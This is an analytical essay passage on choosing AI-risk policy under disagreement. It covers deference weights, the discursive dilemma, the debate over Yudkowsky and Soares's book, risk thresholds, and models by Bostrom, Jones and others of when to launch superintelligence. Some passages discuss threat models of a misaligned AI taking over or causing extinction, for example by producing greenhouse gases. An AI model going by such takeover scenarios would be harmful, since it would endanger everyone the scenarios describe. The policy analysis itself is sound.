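Ngo first worked out many of these ideas in the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, where he argued with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Ngo had written that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Shah thought this was true for researchers but not for people who must decide now, such as a funder considering whether to move nearly all its biosecurity money to AI.

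Ngo replied that even a large difference in credence often has little effect on a decision. One of the examples they discussed was an organisation that would help Yudkowsky to get more work done. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few central claims, to which Yudkowsky might give 90% and Ngo 10%. A funder who simply adopted one of these figures would value the organisation nine times as highly under Yudkowsky's as under Ngo's. But Ngo thought the realistic choice was much narrower. He halved the 90% to correct for overconfidence, gave the result 30% of the weight and gave his own figure the rest:

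0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

This is only about twice the 0.1 the funder would use without giving Yudkowsky special weight. Ngo considers a factor of two negligible in AI safety funding, where the other uncertainties are much larger.

Shah called this "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". He compared it to judging a programme that treats children for worms against one that gives poor people cash. If one person is 70% confident in the case for treating worms and another is 50% confident, their estimates of its value may differ by more than a factor of 1.4, because they may also disagree about how much good it does. Similarly, if AI had a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic would matter in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it matters in more than half of them. A change in one probability can therefore change the value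 of an action by a factor of thousands. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure attributed to Yudkowsky only second-hand, and he became less sure of it during the discussion.

Another commenter disputed Ngo's claim that a factor of two is negligible. In nuclear policy, every available strategy might make war more likely or worse, so a modest change in the probabilities can reverse the choice. The same is true of an AI ban that might drive development into secret programmes. If the expected benefits and harms are close, doubling the weight on one side can determine the choice.

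Ngo then clarified that he would follow several authorities' recommended policies, giving each a share of the resources, rather than compare single actions by their expected value. Shah accepted this as a reasonable model but pointed out that the weights still matter, since lowering an authority's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget. Ngo agreed that people making decisions need some form of deference, but still argued that the weights should depend much more on the quality of people's past recommendations than on their exact probabilities. For instance, someone who correctly predicts what drives AI progress but believes that nobody can influence it would be a poor guide to policy.

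In reply, Shah rated possible ways of judging an authority by how easy they are to use and how well they predict whether following the authority will do good. Past recommendations scored 7 out of 10 as a predictor but 1 for ease, while beliefs scored 3 as a predictor and 5 for ease. These are rough personal judgements, and Shah would combine all the available signs. A decision-maker will probably have to do the same, because hardly anyone has tried the policies that AI authorities recommend.

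### Comparing the parts of a worldview

One commenter on Ngo's essay liked the problem but thought the policy approach was "totally the wrong direction". The commenter objected that both methods treat a worldview as a black box, and that the policy approach goes further by ignoring the beliefs inside it. The commenter would instead examine the beliefs inside each worldview. On this view, most worldviews consist of a few strong claims about how the world works and have no clear implications for anything else, so they conflict in fewer places than it seems, and people can combine the parts that don't conflict.

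Suppose one researcher believes that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) requires two conditions that can't hold together. Another believes that ordinary trial and error solves most technical problems. Both beliefs may have worked in many other areas, but at least one must fail for AI. Averaging them would hide this contradiction without explaining it. The commenter instead advises accepting that one doesn't yet know which belief fails, and studying the situations in which each has worked.

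Ngo replied that some conflicts are too broad for this. An environmentalist and a free-market economist may each know few details of the other's field, but both are confident that the details will prove them right. He agreed that opening the box is better when people can do it, but his proposal is for the decisions they have to make before they succeed. By the end of the exchange, both thought they might not disagree much.

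The 2023 adversarial collaboration supports both approaches, because it identified where the two sides disagreed but hardly changed their estimates. A legislator voting on a ban next month can find out which premises the case for it depends on, but probably can't resolve the dispute about them by then.

### The same premises, the same policies, different reasons

Voting creates another problem, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three legislators agree that they should support a ban only if AI would otherwise be catastrophic and a ban would prevent the catastrophe.

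| | AI would otherwise be catastrophic | A ban would prevent it | Support the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislator B | Yes | No | No |
| Legislator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each legislator is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legislators get a ban if they vote on the premises but not if they vote on the policy. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining opinions can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, treat all people alike and all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective opinions.

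A single decision-maker with three advisers faces the same dilemma. Voting on the premises makes sense if different people are experts on different premises. The decision-maker could ask AI researchers about the danger and arms control specialists about the ban, then draw the conclusion from their answers. Voting on the policy makes more sense if each adviser has thought through how the premises fit together.

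Agreement on a policy can be misleading too. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin described what he called spurious unanimity, in which everyone prefers the same option, but only because their differences in belief and in values happen to cancel out. Suppose two legislators support a licensing law for large AI projects. The first wants to slow AI down and thinks there is a 90% chance that the law will do so. The second wants AI to speed up and thinks there is a 90% chance that the law will help, by reassuring investors. If each counts the outcome they want as +1 and the opposite as −1, both give the law an expected value of

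0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

If they then average their beliefs, both think the law is as likely to slow AI down as to speed it up. Its expected value falls to zero for each of them, so neither has a reason to support it any more. A decision-maker who looked only at their original recommendations would have seen two votes in favour and none against.

People can support a policy for different but compatible reasons. One person may want safety tests because AI could kill everyone, and another because it could help criminals attack hospitals. Both could be right, and the same tests might serve both purposes. In that case, their agreement is better evidence for the policy than the agreement of the two legislators. A spurious majority can still pass a law, but its members are likely to disagree when they have to write the details or when the first results arrive.

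### Borrowing a policy without its premises

The policy approach assumes that a decision-maker can adopt part of an authority's programme without accepting the beliefs behind it. In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier (2025) argues that this isn't true of their programme. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while the largest training projects of 2025 used tens of thousands. Collier calls the limits "the conclusion of a very specific set of beliefs". These include the beliefs that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI, that other systems won't be able to monitor or counter it, and that it will improve its own code so much that its supply of computing power hardly matters.

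Collier thinks the book depends above all on a fast takeoff, a sudden rise from below human ability to far above it. If AI progresses continuously, developers can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance to get safety right. Collier reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, said his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, because she can't see how else he could be certain that every current approach will fail.

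A MIRI researcher defends Yudkowsky in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (IABIED is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The book's story of an AI takeover deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until it has defeated humanity, and the book also allows for thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one. The researcher compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid discovered late. People may have learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone. Slow progress in AI would similarly help people prepare, but it wouldn't give them a second attempt.

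The researcher had also never heard anyone seriously suggest that computing power would be irrelevant. If it were, limiting chips would achieve nothing. A limit of eight chips makes most sense to someone who thinks computing power matters but better methods will steadily reduce the amount needed. Someone could believe this whether takeoff is fast or slow.

Collier conceded in the comments that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been inaccurate. She still thinks the book's argument depends on a radical break between earlier systems and the first dangerous one, because otherwise research on the earlier systems might be enough to prevent disaster. She also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, since AIs might outperform human experts for a long time and still lack the experimental data or practical means to do it. But she would have agreed with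 a book that claimed only that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high.

The two sides agree more about the danger than about the policy. The MIRI researcher argues, and Collier accepts, that one can think AI might cause a catastrophe without expecting a fast takeoff. Whether takeoff is fast matters much more for whether anything weaker than a ban could work. Testing and safety research have a better chance if progress is gradual and the lessons from weaker systems carry over.

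How well the alternatives to a ban would work can matter as much to a decision-maker as whether the risk is 10% or 95%. Suppose the risk is 10% and a working ban would lower it to 2%. If safety testing would lower it to 4%, the ban removes only 2 percentage points more. If testing would achieve nothing, the difference is 8 points. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill notes that someone could logically put the risk at 10% and think that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knows of nobody who holds this view. So the decision-maker can support the ban without adopting the pessimist's 95%, but they need to share the pessimist's low opinion of the alternatives, unless the ban's additional benefit would outweigh its drawbacks anyway.

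Other parts of the programme are easier to adopt. According to a summary quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the book asks readers who reject an immediate halt to at least support preparations that would make a later halt possible. Someone who expects gradual progress can also support these preparations, for different but compatible reasons.

### Comparing minimum policies

Yudkowsky suggested, in the thread where he complained about p(doom), that people ask one another, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The answer can be "nothing". In the running example, the pessimist would answer with a worldwide ban, the optimist with no new rules and the decision-maker perhaps with compulsory testing. The answers reveal disagreements about remedies that a single probability doesn't show.

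Discussing policies can also reveal agreement. One commenter got nowhere arguing with someone about the value of free speech, but when he described the rules he wanted social media sites to adopt, they quickly agreed on them.

Several other commenters thought the question needed more work. It leaves open who would carry out the policy, and an order that the heads of the twenty leading laboratories would follow perfectly is very different from a treaty that governments would have to enforce. "Necessary" is a problem too, because if thirteen different policies would each prevent extinction, none of them is necessary. "Sufficient" implies that a policy either prevents extinction or doesn't, when most policies only make it less likely. As one commenter pointed out, nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for 50 years, though people could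 have discussed which policies would help and how. An answer would also, like a p(doom), give a conclusion without the model of AI behind it.

Decision-makers can fix most of this by asking each authority for the weakest policy that would bring the risk below a stated level, such as 1% by 2100, if a named group of governments carried it out. They should then ask why nothing weaker would do. An authority who favors a ban might answer that small projects will soon be able to build dangerous systems, which is a premise others can examine. Saying only that the danger is enormous doesn't explain why the policy has to be a ban.

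## At what level of risk is a restriction worth its cost?

Two people who agree about the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about a restriction, because they also have to weigh what it costs. The threshold of a restriction is the probability of catastrophe above which it is worth that cost. Suppose a restriction costs C and prevents a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L. Someone who puts the probability of the catastrophe at p expects the restriction to save p × L. It is therefore worth having if p × L is greater than C, which means that

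p > C / L.

If L is 100, a restriction with a cost of 5, perhaps compulsory testing, has a threshold of 5%. The decision-maker, who estimates the risk at 10%, and the pessimist, at 95%, should support it, while the optimist, at 0.1%, should oppose it. A restriction with a cost of 30, perhaps a ban lasting several decades, has a threshold of 30%. The decision-maker should join the optimist in opposing it, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

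A disagreement about the risk affects the choice only if the threshold lies between the two estimates. When the cost is 5, any estimate above 5% leads to the same policy, so the decision-maker needs to consider whether the optimist is right but not whether the pessimist is. When the cost is 30, only the pessimist's estimate could change the decision. Similarly, the choice of pooling rule matters only if the threshold lies between the pooled estimates. Averaging the three estimates in the running example gives 35%, while pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 11%, so the choice of rule affects the policy when the cost is 30 but not when it is 5.

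Most restrictions would remove only part of the risk. If a restriction removes a fraction e of it, the threshold rises to C / (e × L). For example, a ban that lowers the risk from 10% to 2% removes 80% of it. If C is 5 and L is 100, the ban's threshold is 6.25%.

A restriction can also be better than doing nothing but worse than a less costly policy. Suppose each percentage point of risk removed is worth 1, and the decision-maker thinks that testing would lower the risk from 10% to 4% at a cost of 1, while a ban would lower it to 2% at a cost of 5. The ban has a net gain of 3, but testing has a net gain of 5. If the pessimist thinks that, at the same costs, testing would lower the risk only from 95% to 90% and a ban would lower it to 15%, they expect a net gain of 4 from testing and 75 from the ban.

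Knowledge of AI helps in estimating p and e, but C / L is mostly a judgement about values. A cost of 5 means the restriction would be a twentieth as bad as the catastrophe. People who agree on every fact can disagree about this ratio because they care differently about economic growth, liberty, medical progress or people who don't exist yet. Decision-makers can find their own ratio by asking how likely a catastrophe would have to be for them to be indifferent about having the restriction. They should do this before they hear which policy each authority recommends, since it is easy to adjust the ratio to fit a conclusion.

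### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

The biggest downside of a restriction may be that people miss out on the benefits of AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates this loss for people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might be able to cure most of what kills them, including ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

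His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

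(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any p below about 97%. The threshold formula gives the same result: compared with a safe launch, each person loses 1,360 years under a permanent ban and 1,400 in a catastrophe, so C / L is 1,360 / 1,400, or about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The pessimist who puts the risk at 95% would then support a permanent ban, but would oppose one if success meant living for 1,400 years. The decision-maker who puts it at 10% would oppose a ban in both cases.

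### When to launch if safety improves

Most proposed restrictions would only delay superintelligence. Bostrom models a delay by assuming that safety research lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and life expectancy after a successful launch is 1,400 years. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, each worth 14 years of life expectancy, so the gain is 70 years. But each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and losing the 700 years they could have expected from an immediate launch, which is an average loss of 17.5 years. Waiting is clearly better. If the risk is already down to 10%, another year lowers it by only 1 point, which is worth 14 years. The average loss is now 2.5% of 1,260 years, or 31.5, so it is better to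 launch. People also live through the year they spend waiting, but that adds only about one year to the gain.

The best time to launch is when the gain and the cost are equal. Write m₀ for the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r for the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), which is about 0.105 when g is 10%. At a risk of P, waiting a very short time gains r × P for every m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁ that it costs. Setting these equal gives the level of risk at which people should launch:

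P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

When g is 10%, this level is about 19%. The table gives the results for three rates of safety progress.

| Annual fall in risk | Launch at a risk of | Delay from 10% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

With progress of 10% a year, the decision-maker and the optimist should therefore both want to launch immediately, while the pessimist should want to wait about 15 years. On these assumptions, even the pessimist has no reason to want a permanent ban. The delays are longest when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, since fast improvement shortens the wait and waiting gains people little when safety hardly improves. With no progress, the launch level rises back to 97%.

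Two authorities who agree on today's risk can thus disagree about a pause because they expect safety research to progress at different rates. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses much the same condition for when waiting another month is worthwhile, but treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

Bostrom also varies the values in the model. People who care less about years in the distant future have less reason to hurry towards a very long life. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the launch level at 10% progress falls from 19% to 15%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the level rises to 25%. But it can't rise above 34% at this discount rate, however good life becomes. If life after the launch is good enough, people mainly want the best chance of surviving to enjoy it, which can still require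 waiting.

The acceptable risk also depends on how long people have left to live. Under the formula without discounting, someone with 10 years left should want to launch at a risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. A policy that gives priority to the old and the sick would therefore tolerate more risk than one that treats everyone alike, and Bostrom thinks it would usually shorten the best delay.

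A major advance in medicine would have the opposite effect. If treatments developed without superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 to 400 years, the launch level would fall from 19% to 1.7%. One critic of the paper complains that Bostrom treats this possibility as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. That objection seems fair, since the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence being the only way to save most people now alive. Bostrom replies that medical progress on ageing has been slow, but agrees that such an advance would justify a longer wait.

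His more detailed models assume that safety research will speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for a few months or years. In one version, the length of the pause depends on safety tests. He doesn't derive a policy from this, partly because a real pause could fail or backfire.

### Objections to maximising life expectancy

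In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it considers how long and how well people live, but mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

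Bostrom's calculations allow for some reluctance to gamble. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, and one of his models gives less weight to additional years in an already long life, which lowers the launch level somewhat. But the model still assumes that people want a much longer life, and some don't. A person who dislikes the idea of living for centuries, or of living in a world they no longer understand, could reasonably value the benefits of superintelligence far less than Bostrom does.

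Consent is harder to include in a threshold, because it concerns who has the right to take the risk. A government could accept Bostrom's calculation and still think that no company has the right to risk everyone's life. Someone might answer that a long ban also harms people who haven't agreed to it, such as patients who die before a cure arrives. The two cases are equivalent only if exposing people to a new danger is no worse than failing to save them from an old one.

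Another objection is to a footnote where Bostrom says that p could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. A commenter points out that, under the simplest model, it would then be better to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrible. But the commenter argues that anyone who cares at all about future generations should find a 97% chance of killing everyone even worse, because if 3% of people survived, they could have descendants.

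Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show what is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Some people also care how unequal the final outcome is, not just whether everyone had the same chance. The commenter replied that the same problem affects the later models at lower risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%.

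The objection shows that hardly anyone chooses policies by average life expectancy alone, though it doesn't reveal an error in the arithmetic. A decision-maker who would refuse to kill a third of humanity to benefit the rest needs a reason to accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. For some people, the difference between doing harm and allowing it may be such a reason. It is less convincing when the government or company making the decision would launch the system itself.

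The threshold probability also falls if AI could cause something worse than death, because L would then be larger than the loss of everyone's remaining years. Another commenter worries, for example, that the people who control a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, so including them can change the threshold enormously.

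Let V be the value of all future generations, expressed in years of life for each person now alive. Suppose at first that V is the same whether people build superintelligence safely or never build it. Never launching is then worth 40 + V, and a safe launch is worth 1,400 + V. A permanent ban is better when the probability of catastrophe is above

1,360 / (1,400 + V).

The threshold is the original 97% when V is zero. It falls to 10% when V is 12,200, which is equivalent to humanity surviving for another 12,200 years at its present size, with each future year of life counting as much as a present one. If humanity would survive for a million years, the threshold is 0.14%. In that case, the decision-maker who puts the risk at 10% should support a ban, and even the optimist who puts it at 0.1% is close to the threshold.

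However, a successful launch might also benefit future generations. If it made their lives twice as valuable, the threshold for a permanent ban would be about 53% when V is 12,200, and it would stay above 50% no matter how many future people there were. The decision-maker would then oppose the ban again. So a person who cares about future generations also has to consider what their lives would be like without superintelligence, and whether humanity would survive other dangers without it.

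A temporary pause is easier to justify on these values, because future generations can still receive the benefits later. The main long-term danger of waiting is that humanity might die out for some other reason in the meantime. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom describes, people should keep waiting as long as safety improves their chance of a successful launch faster than this danger reduces it. If b is the annual chance of extinction from other causes, this means launching at a risk of

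b / (b + r).

The formula is similar to the earlier one, but b, the danger to humanity from other causes, replaces the individual death rate. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.1% and AI risk falls by 10% a year. The launch level is then 0.9% instead of 19%. The decision-maker should wait about 22 years instead of launching immediately, and the pessimist about 44 years instead of 15. If other dangers were ten times as large, the launch level would be 8.7% and the decision-maker should wait just over a year.

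Future generations can affect when a person would choose to launch, even if that person gives them less weight than people alive today. One commenter suggested testing a case where people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who comes later. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about their own lives should launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19% and their life expectancy is about 910 years. Giving up 10% of that, which leaves about 819 years, would let them wait about ten years longer and lower the risk at launch to about 6%.

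Bostrom's critics and defenders disagree about how much people care about the distant future. Critics point out that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and store nuclear waste so that it stays safe for centuries. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave debts to later generations. Both could be right, because people may give future generations much less weight than themselves and still care strongly about whether humanity survives.

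Bostrom became well known for arguing that the future matters enormously. Häggström quotes his 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking that claim literally, and he says the warning applies even more to the new paper. Together, Bostrom's two calculations could justify almost any policy. Bostrom has said that he regards the new paper's narrow view as one possible voice in a moral parliament, not as a complete guide. A decision-maker who gives some weight to both views should expect a threshold well below 97%, but can't calculate it without deciding how much weight each gets.

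### Weighing economic growth against extinction

Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but also brings an annual chance of extinction. People can use it for as long as they like and then stop. In this model, another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g,

where δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is now the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A typical figure for the value of a year of life in the United States is $250,000, and average consumption is around $40,000, so Jones sets v at 6. With 10% growth, using the AI is worthwhile at first only if the annual risk is below 10% / 6, or about 1.7%.

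As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from additional wealth, so v rises. How quickly it rises depends on their risk aversion, which measures how fast additional consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount. At 2, people can only become so well off, no matter how much they consume.

If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, Jones finds that people with a risk aversion of 1 should use the AI for 40 years. Their consumption would rise 55-fold, but the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they shouldn't use the AI at all with either level of risk aversion. Jones says he made up both annual risks, but the decision depends strongly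 on which one is used.

The model also limits how much risk any amount of wealth can justify. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's figures imply that a person with average consumption today already has 6/7 of the highest possible well-being. That person should refuse a single gamble on infinite wealth if the chance of extinction is above 1/7, or about 14%. The decision-maker who estimates the risk at 10% might still accept the gamble, but the pessimist should refuse it.

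People may value a second century of life almost as much as the first, even if they value a second car much less than the first. Jones finds that people can reasonably accept large risks of extinction if AI also greatly reduces the death rate, even if they are highly risk-averse. Leaving out longer lives largely explains why Jones's wealth-only model supports taking much less risk than Bostrom's model does. Before choosing a threshold, a decision-maker should ask whether an optimistic authority is promising mainly more goods or much longer lives.

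In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) estimate the largest one-time risk of extinction a planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with 30% under a well-behaved AI, and discount the future at 3% a year. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner should accept a risk of up to 45%, but at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. With that lower limit, the optimist, who puts the risk at 0.1%, should develop the AI, while the decision-maker and the pessimist should refuse.

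Such a low limit also depends on an assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with Jones's figure of 6. People in this calculation are already so close to the highest possible well-being that faster growth can hardly help them. The following table compares the published limits with those the same model gives if a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption.

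| Risk aversion | Limit published by Growiec and Prettner | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

At a risk aversion of 1.5, the change raises the limit from 0.28% to 16%, so the decision-maker who puts the risk at 10% should now accept it. The published figure of 0.28% therefore only weakly supports the general claim that even a small chance of extinction outweighs faster growth. But a limit of 8% or 16% is still far below Bostrom's 97%, so caution remains reasonable for people who expect AI to bring mainly wealth.

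In this model, caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on the planner's risk aversion. If the planner lowers the discount rate from 5% to 0.2%, the acceptable risk rises from 34% to 88% at a risk aversion of 1, because future people gain more and more from faster growth. At a risk aversion of 1.5, it falls from 0.28% to 0.08%. In that case, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the highest possible well-being, so a patient planner has little reason to risk extinction to get there sooner.

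Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes later, for example because an AI that was safe at first can't correct its goals when conditions change. If extinction were certain, the planner in their main example should accept the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over. Few voters would think of delayed extinction when they hear a p(doom), but it can affect the choice as much as immediate extinction.

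### Spending as an alternative to stopping

Governments can also pay to reduce the risk while AI development continues. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value an average American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual income of about $85,000. He also compares AI with COVID-19, a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to it.

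How much to spend on AI safety depends on the size of the risk, how much of it money can remove and the value of the lives at stake. In Jones's main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's economic output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output each year for a decade, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. Jones tries many other combinations of assumptions, and most justify spending at least 1% of output a year.

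These figures give no weight to future generations, so a person who cares about them should want to spend more. But nobody knows how effective the money would be. Jones finds that spending nothing can be best when the risk is low and spending has little effect. Large sums could also attract projects that are labeled safety research but don't make AI safer, which would lower the return on each additional dollar.

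Spending on safety has a threshold too, but above it the amount can vary with the risk. Under Jones's main assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the decade is above about 0.24%. If the three estimates in the running example applied to the next ten years, the optimist at 0.1% should spend nothing, the decision-maker at 10% should spend about 40% of economic output each year, and the pessimist at 95% should spend about 60%. Governments are unlikely to consider sums anywhere near this large. But the decision-maker's amount is much closer to the pessimist's than to the optimist's, so when deciding how much to spend, the decision-maker has much more reason to resolve the disagreement with the optimist.

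## What if no probability can be trusted?

Comparing a risk with a threshold helps only if the estimate of the risk is reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no current estimate is good enough to base laws on, because nobody can show why one figure is better than another. A government that restricted AI because of a 10% risk couldn't explain to the people burdened by the restrictions where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they accept that companies may find such forecasts useful.

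### Three ways to justify a forecast

Most risk estimates rely on induction from past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but a different choice might change an insurer's estimate by only about 20%. For AI, the reference classes people have tried are the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

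A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people would keep control.

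Physical limits can settle a few narrower questions. According to Breakthrough Journal, a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that AI couldn't cause extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. But RAND found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce extremely potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The journal's writers ask why an AI able to take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads. Such deductions depend heavily on assumptions about what an AI could do, which are a large part of what experts disagree about.

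Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found much the same speculation that other people offer about superintelligent AI.

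People often trust a forecaster because of a good record on other questions. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that such a record describes the forecaster's overall approach, not any single estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, the better forecaster would have a 95% chance of the better score only after about a hundred million questions.

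This figure overstates the problem, because most of those questions concern events with probabilities above 1%, on which the two forecasters would give identical answers. About a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and every event had a true probability below 1%. Researchers could then learn who exaggerates small risks in general, but they still wouldn't know whether skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI.

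Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event can expect almost no penalty. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. There may also be reasons why forecasters underestimate the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor set these aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their figures.

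*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, replies that forecasts of nuclear war have similar problems. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Yet few people conclude that governments should ignore the danger. Estimates for AI vary much more, but both sides describe the difference as a matter of degree.

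If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument counts against low estimates of the risk as much as high ones. The optimist's 0.1% has no better reference class than the pessimist's 95%, so a decision-maker can't reject the 95% as baseless and then rely on the 0.1%.

### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader who commented on their essay was happy with such policies but asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The reader added that someone who considers the risk unknowable can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

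A decision-maker who doesn't know the risk should ask how each policy would perform at both the low and high ends of the range of possible risks. Testing only against a negligible risk would rule out most insurance. A family whose house never burns down would have been richer without fire insurance, but few people consider that a reason not to buy it.

Many proposals do well whether the risk is low or high. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, building early warning systems and hiring more technical experts into government. AI Futures Project supports several of the same measures and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should start now to build the capacity to oversee AI, because this will take years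 and nobody knows what the most powerful systems will be able to do.

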